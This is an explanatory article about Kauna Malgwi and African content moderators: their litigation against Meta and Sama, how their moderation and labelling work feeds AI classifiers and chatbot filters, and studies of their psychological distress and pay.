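# Kauna Malgwi on content moderation as the hidden human labour behind AI safety

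## Who is Kauna Malgwi, and what was the work?

Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi is a Nigerian clinical psychologist and labour organiser. From 2019 to 2023 she worked in Nairobi as a content moderator for Facebook, reviewing posts in Hausa, the main language of northern Nigeria. She was formally employed by a contractor called Sama, rather than by Facebook or its parent company, Meta. She has since become one of the better-known advocates for content moderators in Africa. She mainly argues that moderators do a hidden part of the labour that makes AI systems safe, and that this labour injures them. In *The Silent Toll of AI Safety*, she describes AI that depends on such injuries as "exploitative" rather than "safe".

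That claim holds only if moderators' decisions feed into AI systems and the companies that benefit bear some responsibility for what happens to the moderators. Lawyers have disputed Meta's responsibility in Kenyan courts since 2022, partly in litigation that Malgwi helped to bring.

### Training and public roles

Malgwi grew up in Maiduguri, in northeastern Nigeria, and left for Abuja with her family because of the Boko Haram Islamist insurgency. This matters to her argument because many African moderators come from places with wars, and the posts they review often show those same wars. She first planned to become a medical doctor, then turned to clinical psychology. In *A Mental Health Intervention for Data Workers*, Malgwi (2025) describes herself as a registered clinical psychologist with a master's degree from USIU-Africa, a university in Nairobi, and reports that she developed post-traumatic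 stress disorder from the job.

Malgwi is now the wellness and mental health lead of the African Content Moderators Union, which moderators voted to form in Nairobi in 2023, and heads its Nigeria chapter. TIME magazine named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI in September 2024, a few months after she testified at the European Parliament. She is a doctoral student and a 2026–27 fellow of the Institute for the Cooperative Digital Economy. According to her fellowship page, hosted by the Platform Cooperativism Consortium, her subject is the mental harm that platform work does to moderators in the Global South, with the union and a tech workers' cooperative as case studies.

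Malgwi is a witness, clinician, union officer and litigant. These roles give her access to workers whom few outside researchers could reach. They also give her a stake in what her research finds, and she and her co-authors acknowledge this openly in their work.

### What a moderator does

Content moderation means reviewing what users post and deciding whether it breaks a platform's rules. Data labelling, or annotation, means tagging text, images or video so that a machine-learning system can learn from them. The two overlap. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026), which Malgwi co-wrote, cites a view of moderation as a specialised form of annotation done almost in real time. It adds that moderation requires more judgement than ordinary tagging, because moderators keep encountering posts that the guidelines don't cover.

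Malgwi calls everyone in these jobs a data worker, whether they moderate, annotate or label. The broad term helps her argument because it makes a Facebook moderator's grievance a grievance about AI as well. It has some basis in people's careers. Mophat Okinyi, another co-author of the study, was both a data labeller and a quality analyst at Sama, and Sama's Kenyan staff also classified disturbing material to train ChatGPT.

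Sama is an outsourcing company, a contractor that employs data workers on behalf of a technology company. Outsourcing companies have human managers, whereas crowdsourcing platforms use software to hand out small tasks to scattered freelancers. In February 2019, Meta announced Facebook's first review centre in sub-Saharan Africa, located in Nairobi, with Sama as its partner. Hellerstein (2023) reports in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* that Sama went on to supply most of Facebook's moderation for the continent.

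Moderators review items in Facebook's own software, for instance after a user has reported them. They have to watch even a killing to the end, because the task is to find exactly where the item violates a policy, and a violation can come at any point. They then match what they have seen to a rule and a category, such as graphic violence, child sexual abuse, self-harm or hate speech. Malgwi says moderators have to decide within seconds and that managers hold them to strict productivity metrics. She says they do this eight hours a day, five days a week.

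Moderators have to escalate some content as well as remove it. Malgwi has described escalating terrorist content before attacks could happen, and believes this probably saved lives.

Her account doesn't make clear how fast moderators had to work. Nobody can watch a three-minute video in ten seconds, so the "seconds" presumably apply to the decision and not to the viewing. She also gives no figure for the quota. The pace matters to her case because she attributes the injury partly to it. Her term "algorithmic trauma" covers harm from material viewed on a screen over months, at a rate that no single shocking event would match.

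Pidoux and colleagues argue that platforms write their guidelines for English-speaking countries, and that moderators elsewhere must apply them to politics and speech the guidelines do not cover. A Hausa moderator judging a local insult or a clip from a local conflict would then have to supply the context quickly and from their own knowledge. This is one reason the union demands that the work be recognised as skilled.

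### What recruits knew beforehand

According to TIME's *Kauna Malgwi* (2024), Malgwi signed up in 2019 for what she thought was call-centre work, and only afterwards discovered that it involved viewing wartime atrocities, rapes and suicides. A Sama spokesperson disputed this, telling the magazine that "all team members understood the nature of the work before starting."

The two statements could both be true, because Malgwi is describing what she believed when she signed up, and Sama is describing what staff knew before they began. A recruit could answer a vague advertisement and then learn during induction exactly what the work involved. Whether that counts as fair warning depends on what the recruit had already given up by then. It would come late for someone who had moved to another country for the job.

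Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts at the same office, also says the job advertisements failed to warn of the extreme content. His account appears in a BBC report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks company conduct. Sama called his allegations "disappointing and inaccurate". Two similar accounts from recruits of different nationalities are stronger evidence than one, though both come from people in litigation with the company. The advertisements and contracts would settle most of the matter, but neither side quotes them in its public statements.

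### The lawsuits in Kenya

The litigation began with Motaung. Sama fired him in 2019 after he led more than 100 colleagues in organising, and in February 2022 he and other current and former employees gave their accounts to TIME. They described widespread trauma, very low pay and union-busting, according to a MediaWell excerpt of the magazine's later reporting. In May 2022 Motaung sued Meta and Sama in Nairobi, alleging human trafficking, erratic wages, too little psychological care, union suppression and breaches of staff privacy and dignity. He asked for compensation, the right to unionise, and the same healthcare and pay for outsourced moderators as for Meta's own employees.

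Meta argued that it could not be sued in Kenya because it is legally based in the United States and Ireland and had not hired Motaung. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* gives the fullest account of what followed. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri of the Employment and Labour Relations Court refused to drop Meta from the case, accepting among other things that the company offers its products in Kenya and earns advertising revenue there. Meta challenged the ruling, and the same judge did not let Motaung's lawyers serve papers on Meta abroad until January 2024.

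By then a larger case had overtaken his. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would close its moderation centre, and Malgwi lost her job along with about 260 others, by TIME's count. (Other accounts give "over 200" or "more than 180".) The cuts particularly affected people who handled additional languages such as Hausa and Zulu, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta moved the work to Majorel, a Luxembourg outsourcing company.

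Accounts differ on who ended the arrangement. TIME reports that Sama pulled out, and Sama calls this a business decision unrelated to the whistleblowing. Nothias writes that Meta decided to close the hub. Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the moderators' legal team, says Meta intended all along to switch contractors. The difference matters for judging Meta's motive, because Meta may have lost its contractor or may have chosen to replace a workforce that had begun to organise.

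In March 2023, 43 moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, and the group later grew to about 184 (reports range from 183 to 185). They claimed that Sama had never issued a proper redundancy notice and had made them redundant as punishment for organising. They also claimed that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*, a timeline of the case, records that none of the former Sama moderators who applied to Majorel got an interview.

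That pattern is suggestive because, if the work carried on under another contractor, the jobs had not really disappeared. An employer short of trained moderators would also normally want people with years of experience. But a client can change suppliers for reasons of cost or reputation, and the lack of interviews does not show who gave an instruction, if anybody did. A trial could bring this out through documents and testimony, but there has not been one.

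More than 150 workers voted to form the union at a meeting in Nairobi in May 2023. They included people who had moderated or labelled content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT. Context's *Mental trauma*, a report from that autumn, put membership at around 400, mostly Kenyans but also Nigerians, Ghanaians, Ugandans, Ethiopians and South Africans. Some joined in secret for fear of losing their jobs. Sama said it had applauded the union's formation and had policies to support freedom of association. That seems hard to reconcile with Motaung's account of his dismissal.

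The moderators won the early rulings in the redundancy case. A judge suspended the redundancies in March 2023, and in April the court ruled that it had jurisdiction. In June Justice Byram Ongaya issued interim orders that kept the moderators' wages in place and required Meta to provide medical, psychiatric and psychological care. The court also held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they reviewed content in Meta's proprietary software. Malgwi's side values this finding most. It addresses who controlled the work, not just the employment contract. But the judge made the finding before any trial, and Meta appealed.

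In August 2023 the parties agreed to mediation under Willy Mutunga, a former Chief Justice of Kenya. The talks collapsed in October. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the other side of stalling by repeatedly asking for extensions, and of refusing accountability. According to DW, the talks failed because the moderators rejected an offer as too low. These accounts can both be true, but any offer means that Meta and its contractors did more than stall.

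The moderators then asked the court to hold Meta in contempt for unpaid wages. Justice Mathews Nduma Nderi refused in December 2023, finding that Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" breached the order, according to Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023). In September 2024, TIME reported that Meta had still not made the redundancy payments the moderators believed they were owed.

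Later that month Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals and cleared both cases for trial. The ruling settled where the moderators could sue, but not whether Meta had wronged them. AP reported that they were seeking $1.6 billion. That figure is uncertain, because Nothias says a separate suit against Meta, over violence in Ethiopia, sought a restitution fund of 1.6 billion.

Meta has said little in public about the merits of the case. It told Context that it takes its responsibility to reviewers seriously, requires its partners to provide "industry-leading pay, benefits and support", and has independent auditors check that they do. Its legal position throughout has been that it has no presence in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. Elsewhere, the company has agreed to pay outsourced moderators. According to Context, Facebook settled a claim by over 10,000 moderators, who also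 worked for outside vendors, for $85 million, and a judge in California approved the deal in 2021. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing.

### Where the cases stand in December 2026

No court has ruled on the merits of Motaung's case or the larger group's. Justice Nderi was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026, but the court adjourned them to an unspecified date, allAfrica reported in *Kenya* (2026). That adjournment is the last reported step in either suit. Another 30 former moderators have sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

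Kenya's politicians have been moving in the opposite direction from its judges. Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026), in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*, report that President William Ruto told representatives of Sama in December 2024 that the government had changed the law and nobody could take them to court any more. The amendments to a business law bill that parliament passed in August 2026 instead make contractors such as Sama answer workers' claims, even where another company benefits from the work. This helps Meta and other foreign companies that outsource work to Kenya, but not Sama. Otieno and colleagues do not say whether the amendments apply to cases already before the courts, which is what matters most to Malgwi and the other claimants.

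Sama has less business from which to pay anyone. It had continued to do other work for Meta after leaving moderation, but in April 2026 it announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after losing a Meta contract (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). If the law sends workers to the contractor, they can recover only what the contractor is able to pay. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that works on technology in Africa, made a related complaint in November that workers end up chasing the contractor while the company that benefits stands back (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, 2026). The group wants compensation for the workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

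## How does moderation feed AI systems, and is it AI safety work?

Human judgement reaches AI systems through at least three kinds of paid work, which writers often treat as one. Platforms train software on moderators' decisions about posts. Labellers tag toxic text so that a developer can build a filter for a chatbot. Raters compare a chatbot's answers so that the developer can train it to give better ones. Malgwi did the first kind of work, moderating posts for Facebook. Mophat Okinyi, a colleague in the union, did the second, labelling toxic text for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

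### From a moderator's decision to a classifier

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort new items into categories, such as "hate speech" or "allowed". Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that the company's engineers start with a general model that can recognise what is in a photo or interpret text, then build narrower models on top of it that predict, say, whether a post is hate speech. A separate system uses the prediction to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. A new classifier's predictions are often uncertain, so reviewers make the final decision. Each decision also gives the classifier another example to learn from, and after thousands of these it becomes more accurate.

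In November 2024 Meta wrote that whenever reviewers make a decision, "we use that information to train our technology". So the evidence that Malgwi's work helped to train AI comes from Meta itself as well as from people who are suing the company.

Meta concedes that reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them harmless, and that a lot of their decisions on these posts did little to improve its technology. It now ranks posts for review by how severe they are, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. As classifiers take over the easy cases, people can concentrate on severe and ambiguous ones. Meta presents this as a good use of human skill, but by training the software, moderators probably also raise the share of disturbing material in their own queues.

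The examples are scarcer in some languages than in others. *Content moderation* (Gebrekidan, 2024) draws on first-hand experience at Sama's Nairobi office and interviews with former colleagues. Gebrekidan writes that Facebook's software could not yet identify violating posts in Ethiopian languages by itself, so Facebook had moderators annotate hate speech as well as delete it. Sama hired only eight Tigrinya speakers in March 2021, during the war in Tigray, and twelve more in 2022. With so few reviewers, each presumably supplied a large share of any Tigrinya examples used to train the classifier.

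By a rough calculation, each of these examples costs about two cents in wages. One of Gebrekidan's interviewees says moderators had 50 seconds for each item. Malgwi's conference abstract *From Silicon Scars to Solidarity* gives the same figure, but it draws on Gebrekidan's report at that point, so the two sources may not be independent. A moderator who kept exactly to that pace for eight unbroken hours would make 576 decisions. At the basic pay Gebrekidan reports, $1.50 an hour, the moderator would earn $12 for the day. A team of twenty, roughly the size Gebrekidan gives for one African language, would make 11,520 decisions a day for $240.

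In practice, the time per item would have varied. The 50 seconds counted towards an average handling time, so a moderator could presumably offset a long video with several quick items. Sama raised monthly pay by half after TIME's exposé in 2022, which would bring the cost to about three cents per item. Meta also paid Sama more than the moderators' wages. Even so, Meta got both a decision on a post and a training example for a small sum.

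### A filter for ChatGPT

In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reported for TIME that OpenAI took the idea of a toxicity detector from social media companies. ChatGPT's predecessor, GPT-3, had learned from hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. Nobody could clean a dataset that large by hand, so OpenAI needed an automated detector. From November 2021, it sent tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, some of which described child sexual abuse, murder or torture in detail. About three dozen workers read and labelled the passages, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

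OpenAI trained a detector on these labels. The detector could be built into ChatGPT to catch toxic text before it reached the user, and could also help remove such text from the data used to train later models. OpenAI confirmed that the Sama workers had contributed to both efforts.

Sama paid the labellers between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax, depending on seniority and performance, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors, and that workers could earn up to $3.74, though it would not say which jobs paid that much. Three employees said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70. Even at 250, a labeller had about two minutes for each passage, more than twice as long as a Facebook moderator had for an item. But some passages ran to well over a thousand words,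 and the right label was not always obvious. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story in which a character's consent became ambiguous counted as sexual violence, and the document Perrigo saw contains no answer.

Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. It said OpenAI had added illegal categories to a separate pilot project for collecting images, which OpenAI attributed to a miscommunication. Employees said their managers had instead cited TIME's report that month on the Facebook moderators. The pay and conditions are therefore part of the history of the first ChatGPT, and are poor evidence of how developers build filters in 2026.

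### Ranking a chatbot's answers

A filter blocks bad text after a chatbot has produced it. To change what the chatbot tends to write, developers also use feedback data, meaning human judgements of its answers. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes the method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several possible answers to a prompt, and the developer retrains the model on the rankings. In the common version, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until the second model scores its answers highly.

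Privacy International distinguishes general labellers from experts, such as doctors who label medical data. Job advertisements suggest a large shift towards experts. Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) counted more than 5,770 postings in four months of 2025 by Mindrift, a platform that recruits "AI tutors" to correct and refine chatbots' answers. Some of these tutors have graduate degrees in subjects like physics.

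However, the postings are weak evidence of how much expert work there is. They had only 238 distinct titles, Mindrift did not promise any work, and some recruits waited months for a task. Antonio Casilli, a professor at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, doubts that chatbots have created a need for a new kind of worker, because companies were already hiring people with doctorates to train simple image recognition systems. Joan Kinyua, who heads Kenya's Data Labelers Association, says people with PhDs get the same pay for annotation as everyone else. Mindrift's sister platform was still recruiting ordinary annotators in South Africa and India.

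Developers can also have another AI model do the ranking, guided by written principles. People still write the principles and check samples, but this presumably takes fewer people than ranking everything by hand. Companies seldom disclose how much of their feedback comes from people, so it is hard to estimate how many raters this method has replaced.

### Who did which work

The AI that Malgwi helped to train is Meta's software for detecting banned posts, as TIME's profile of her correctly says. The profile also calls her a leading voice on the data work that "underpins so much of today's advanced AI". That fairly describes the people she speaks for, but a reader could easily conclude that she worked on chatbots.

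Okinyi did work on one, as a labeller of sexual text. Yet Rowe (2023), in *'It's destroyed me completely'*, introduces Okinyi as a former "content moderator" for ChatGPT. Okinyi uses the same title in an interview, *The human cost of AI*, so it isn't just a journalist's shorthand. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* likewise mentions a "content moderator" who read up to 700 pieces of explicit text a day, which sounds more like labelling than Facebook moderation.

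A May 2024 open letter to President Biden from 97 data workers in Nairobi, which Privacy International quotes, combines labelling and moderation more thoroughly. The workers wrote that they label images and text to train tools like ChatGPT, and that their work involves watching beheadings and child abuse. This reasonably describes the group as a whole, since the signatories included both labellers and moderators. But the labellers Perrigo interviewed read text, and it was mainly the Facebook moderators who had to watch videos.

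Mozilla's *The Humans in the Machine*, a podcast episode about data workers, at first treats moderation and work on ChatGPT as separate jobs. The presenter explains that moderators' decisions train AI systems, and adds that some people at the union's founding meeting had also worked on ChatGPT. But the presenter later refers to "moderators, like Richard", meaning Richard Mathenge, who led a team that labelled text for ChatGPT.

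The loose wording reflects some real overlap between moderation and data labelling. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, whose respondents the union recruited through its own network, 78 of 81 identified as moderators, and 18 of those 78 had also labelled data. The other three had only labelled. Gebrekidan describes Sama housing an estimated 1,500 labellers in its main building and about 200 Facebook moderators in a secluded one behind it.

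Distinguishing between the jobs helps establish what each company owes and to which workers. OpenAI has no obvious responsibility for what Malgwi saw, nor does Meta for what Okinyi read. A general complaint about "AI companies" would let each company blame the other.

### Did moderators also train the language models?

Pidoux and colleagues conclude that moderators' work "is being reused in the training of LLMs", or large language models. They reason that the companies behind Llama, Gemini and ChatGPT own social media platforms, that these platforms rely on outsourced moderators, and that developers train language models on social media data.

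The point about ownership applies to Meta, which runs Facebook and built Llama, and to Google, which runs YouTube. It applies less directly to ChatGPT, which is linked to a platform through Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and the owner of LinkedIn.

A bigger problem is that "reused" is ambiguous. A company that trains a model on Facebook posts benefits because moderators have already removed the worst ones. Their work contributes to the model, but less directly than labelling the data used to train a classifier. Pidoux and colleagues do not identify a case in which a developer trained a chatbot on moderators' decisions themselves. OpenAI's need for a filter also suggests that scraped text still contained a lot of harmful material despite moderation across the internet.

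Their conclusion has better support now that Meta uses language models as moderators. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that people train the new systems, and that the company compares the systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying them. The models therefore have to meet a standard based partly on human moderators' judgement. But Meta credits "expert teams" with the training and does not mention contractors, so it is unclear how much outsourced workers contributed to the new systems, let alone a Hausa team that Sama disbanded in 2023.

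By June 2026 Meta had used language models to replace about half of its human review requests, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the same report, says the company wanted to pass 90% for some formats by the end of the year. PYMNTS's *Meta Phases Out Human Moderators as AI Detection Outpaces Teams* reports that Meta expects the software to take on "repetitive reviews of graphic content". That would spare people some of the most harmful viewing, but many of them would lose their jobs. Malgwi has predicted that demand for this kind of human labour will only grow, but demand for human moderators at Meta is shrinking.

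### Can AI be safe if making it injures people?

In *The Silent Toll of AI Safety*, Malgwi writes that people rely on digital safety, which in turn relies on the well-being of thousands of moderators. What she calls her main argument is that if "our AI safety models" rest on the psychological destruction of workers in the Global South, then the AI is exploitative and not "safe". She wants moderators' injuries to be treated as a question of AI ethics, while companies might prefer to treat them as a labour dispute or a medical matter.

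Whether moderation is AI safety work depends on what "safe" means. A chatbot's outputs are safe if it doesn't produce abuse or help people do harm. Its production is ethical if the company didn't injure or exploit people in making it. For alignment researchers, safety means that an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended and stays under human control, including when it becomes more capable than its supervisors.

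An AI system can be safe in one of these senses and not in another. A filter that blocks every abusive answer works just as well even if the people who labelled its training examples have nightmares. If "safe" refers to outputs, Malgwi's contrast fails, because the same system could be both safe and exploitative.

She could reply that the narrow definition is the problem. The Global Center on AI Governance, which co-hosted a workshop on the subject in Nairobi in April 2026, defines AI safety as "safely made, safe to deploy, safe to use and maintain". AI that injures the people who make it is not safely made, so her conclusion follows from this definition. Anyone who prefers the narrower definition can still reject that conclusion. The broader definition is politically useful because it puts pressure on companies that advertise their products as safe. But the accusation that companies knowingly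 let preventable injuries happen is serious under either definition, however well their products perform.

The same distinctions help answer whether moderators do AI safety work. Okinyi's labelling was AI safety work in the sense that it made a chatbot's outputs safer. Malgwi's moderation made Facebook safer and trained moderation software, so "platform safety" describes it better. Neither has much to do with alignment. Ranking answers comes closer, because developers use the rankings to shape a chatbot's general behaviour. Some of that ranking involves harmful answers, but the workers with the best claim to have contributed to alignment are often not the ones who saw the worst material. A physicist who corrects a chatbot's mistakes, for example, has a very different job from someone who watches footage of killings.

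### Do distressed moderators make worse decisions?

Malgwi also gives companies a self-interested reason to care about moderators' wellbeing. She writes that burnt-out or traumatised moderators judge less accurately, so more hate speech gets through and platforms silence more legitimate political speech. If she is right, the damage could spread beyond individual posts, because the classifier is also trained on the moderators' wrong decisions.

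She cites no study for this claim, but the symptoms she describes make it plausible. A moderator who has gone numb might let a violent post pass, and one who sees threats everywhere might remove a harmless one.

Sama should have had some of the data needed to check. Gebrekidan reports that moderators lost a bonus of $100 a quarter if their accuracy fell below 90%, so someone was scoring their accuracy. Researchers could compare those scores with moderators' symptoms over time, but the 50-second target would make it hard to separate the effects of trauma from those of tiredness and haste. The scores presumably measured agreement with Facebook's policies, and moderators could disagree sharply about what those policies required. Gebrekidan describes fortnightly meetings at which Amharic and Tigrinya speakers, whose communities were on opposite sides of a war, argued over hate speech. Sama's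 managers could not resolve some of the disputes.

A company that cares only about accuracy can replace its moderators instead of looking after them. Meta says its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing against violating content and find 10% more violations, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems handle nuance badly, particularly outside English. Both claims could be true, since an average over all posts can hide poor results in smaller languages. Those poor results would be a reason to keep people who know Hausa or Tigrinya, but a company concerned only with accuracy would have a reason to protect their health only if distress impairs their decisions. Malgwi's moral argument doesn't depend on whether distress makes moderators less accurate.

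## What does the evidence show about harm and pay?

That argument depends on the harm being real and on companies having been able to prevent at least some of it. Malgwi has co-written two studies on these questions, both published in 2026, and presented a smaller one of her own. Together with other researchers' work, these studies are strong evidence that many African moderators are in serious distress. It is much less clear how much of the distress comes from the content and how much from the way outsourcing companies treat their staff.

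### How distressed are African moderators?

*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. Malgwi and Gebrekidan are among its nine authors. Nearly all the respondents had worked through outsourcing companies on Meta's platforms or TikTok.

The survey used the CORE-10, a questionnaire with ten questions about the past week, covering anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, everyday functioning and risk to oneself. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, for a total between 0 and 40. A score of 10 or below is in the healthy range, a score above 20 means moderate-to-severe distress, and 25 or more means severe distress. The CORE-10 measures general distress and cannot diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

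The moderators' average score was 21.9. Seventy-four of the 134 (55%) had moderate-to-severe or severe distress, including 48 in the severe range. Only nine had low or healthy scores.

Former Meta moderators did worst, with an average score of 25.9 and 38 out of 49 in the top two categories. Abdelkadir and colleagues give a figure of 47% for TikTok, but this matches only the former moderators (16 out of 34). The figure for current TikTok moderators was 14 out of 44 (32%), and for both groups together it was 30 out of 78 (38%).

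These percentages describe the people who answered and may not hold for African moderators in general. The researchers recruited through moderators' own online groups, with help from members. They acknowledge that this could have missed people with weaker ties to those groups, that non-disclosure agreements may have kept others away, and that all the scores are self-reported. Groups like these probably attract people with grievances, which would push the average up. But some of the most distressed moderators may have avoided a survey that came with a warning that it could bring back bad experiences.

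The sample also included no current Meta moderators. Journalists had recently revealed the secret site where they worked, and the researchers feared the company would be watching them closely. The Meta figures therefore cover only people who had left or lost the job, and comparing them with figures for all TikTok moderators would be misleading.

### Are moderators elsewhere better off?

Abdelkadir and colleagues compare their average of 21.9 with one of 10.69 for moderators in other regions, and conclude that African moderators are worse off than the global average. The lower figure comes from *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025), which surveyed 160 moderators at a single company in the entertainment industry. Of these, 100 worked in Asia, 57 in North America and two in Europe. About 80% of the company's moderators took part, so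 a self-selected minority could not have dominated the results. But the company sent out the survey link, so some staff may have answered cautiously even though the survey was anonymous.

The bigger problem is that the African moderators saw distressing material more often. About 66% of them saw it several times a day, while only 29% of the company's moderators saw it at least daily. Spence and DeMarco also report scores by frequency of exposure, which allows a fairer comparison.

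| Group | Number of people | Average CORE-10 score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former Meta moderators, Africa | 49 | 25.9 | Abdelkadir and colleagues |
| Former TikTok moderators, Africa | 34 | 21.1 | Abdelkadir and colleagues |
| Current TikTok moderators, Africa | 44 | 17.2 | Abdelkadir and colleagues |
| One company's moderators with daily exposure | 46 | 16.9 | Spence and DeMarco |
| All of that company's surveyed moderators | 160 | 10.7 | Spence and DeMarco |

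Current TikTok moderators in Africa score almost the same as the company's staff who see distressing content every day. The comparison is rough because the 16.9 appears to be adjusted for factors such as age, sex and time in the job. Still, it suggests that much of the 11-point gap reflects how often people see distressing content and whether they still have the job, rather than which continent they work on.

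This doesn't clear the companies, since they decide how much disturbing material each moderator reviews. If African moderators see more of it than others, that greater exposure is part of their working conditions.

The scores are also high compared with the general population's, though the two papers give different averages for that group. Abdelkadir and colleagues put it at 9.9, while Spence and DeMarco cite a study of 535 adults that found 4.7. By the first figure, the company's moderators are about as distressed as the general population. The African moderators' average is more than double either figure.

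### From distress to diagnosis

Abdelkadir and colleagues recount a December 2024 Guardian report that more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya had been diagnosed with severe PTSD caused by graphic content. A clinical diagnosis is stronger evidence of illness than a questionnaire score, but estimating a rate from these diagnoses would require knowing how many people were examined and how they came to be examined. Many of those diagnosed may also have been among the moderators suing Meta, whose claims depended partly on the diagnoses. This doesn't suggest that the diagnoses were wrong, but it is a reason not to generalize from them to moderators who never joined a case.

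Questionnaires can produce much higher estimates of PTSD than clinical interviews. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 19 moderators in the United States both a PTSD questionnaire and an interview with a trained clinical assessor. Five of the 19 (26.3%) reached the questionnaire's threshold for probable PTSD, but only one (5.3%) met the criteria in the interview. In a separate sample of 166 moderators, recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, 25.9% reached the questionnaire's threshold. If the questionnaire overstated PTSD to the same extent in that sample, the true rate would be far lower, but 19 people are too few to calculate a reliable correction.

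In the interviews, Gauthier and colleagues compared the American moderators with 26 data labellers and technical-support workers who did not expect to see distressing content. The moderators had more severe PTSD symptoms than the comparison group and were more likely to have a current mood disorder, although the two groups had similar incomes and hours. This supports Malgwi's claim that moderation is harmful, but it also suggests that her broad category of "data workers" combines people with quite different risks to their mental health.

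Malgwi's own study is the smallest, with nine moderators from TikTok and Meta, whom she interviewed and assessed with standard psychological tests. All nine had symptoms of PTSD or anxiety, and she reports that symptoms persisted after people left the job. She also describes women dealing with harassment and gaps in childcare, and men self-medicating because of pressure to appear masculine.

Even with a random sample, a result of nine out of nine would be compatible with a true rate as low as about two-thirds. She doesn't explain in her abstract how she found the nine participants, and having symptoms is a much weaker criterion than having a disorder. A study this small can show what the harm looks like and suggest what to ask in a larger one, but it can't show how common the harm is.

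### Content or working conditions?

Abdelkadir and colleagues argue that "systemic" factors drive the crisis, along with the content. They tested some possible factors with a regression, which estimates how the distress score changes with one factor when the others stay the same. Distress scores were 0.9 points higher for each step up a seven-step scale of exposure frequency. People who used drugs or medication to cope scored 7 points higher, though this use could be a result of their distress as much as a cause. After adjusting for these and other factors, they found no significant difference in distress between Meta and TikTok moderators.

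The regression did not include pay, working hours, work permits or the quality of counselling, so the argument that these things damage moderators' health rests on the interviews and the survey's written answers.

Several of the moderators interviewed had answered advertisements for "customer service" or "translation". Some had moved to Kenya on short permits that their employers failed to renew, so they feared the police and could not travel home. One described a Nigerian colleague who could not go home because of her permit and later died; the researchers report her death as a suicide. Another said that after finishing his videos for the hour he had to keep refreshing an empty queue, because managers tracked how much he used the system.

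Fear of arrest plausibly makes a stressful job worse, but 15 interviews with people chosen partly for their detailed survey answers can't show how much each problem adds.

Among the 166 moderators Gauthier and colleagues studied, those who thought their employer cared less about wellness were more depressed, while daily hours spent on distressing content did not predict depression or PTSD symptoms. The employer's culture didn't predict PTSD symptoms either. But Spence and DeMarco, like Abdelkadir's team, found that people exposed more frequently were more distressed. Exposure and the employer's culture probably both matter, and PTSD and depression may have somewhat different causes.

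Malgwi's idea of "algorithmic trauma" is plausible but untested, because none of these studies tested whether moderators who work at a faster pace or under a higher quota have worse symptoms.

Former TikTok moderators averaged 21.1 on the CORE-10, against 17.2 for current ones. Abdelkadir and colleagues take this as evidence of trauma that lasts after the job ends, but the comparison is harder to interpret than it first appears. Several interviewees do describe lasting harm. One father said he had become overprotective of his small daughter and afraid of blood, and sometimes kept away from his family during flashbacks.

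But the regression suggests that unemployment could explain much of the gap. Compared with former moderators who had no other job, current moderators scored 3.7 points lower and former moderators who had found other work scored 4.1 points lower. Former moderators with a new job were therefore doing about as well as people still moderating. However, distress can also stop people from finding work, and the most distressed moderators may be the most likely to leave.

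Participants answered the survey only once, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations. To do that, researchers would need to follow the same people from before they start the job until well after they leave.

### Does company counselling help?

Outsourcing companies offer moderators individual counselling, group sessions and team activities. All 15 interviewees in Abdelkadir and colleagues' study found these unhelpful and doubted that the sessions were confidential. Some said that what they told counsellors reached their managers. Others thought the counsellors lacked the skills to help. One counsellor only told a moderator that everything would be okay, and another asked a moderator to go back over the worst part of an image.

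There were also too few counsellors. One current TikTok moderator calculated that two therapists could see at most 42 people a day, on a shift of more than 200. A former Meta moderator who had gone home to South Africa was given a Kenyan phone number that she couldn't afford to call. Interviewees said some counsellors passed moderators' concerns to senior management, but nothing changed.

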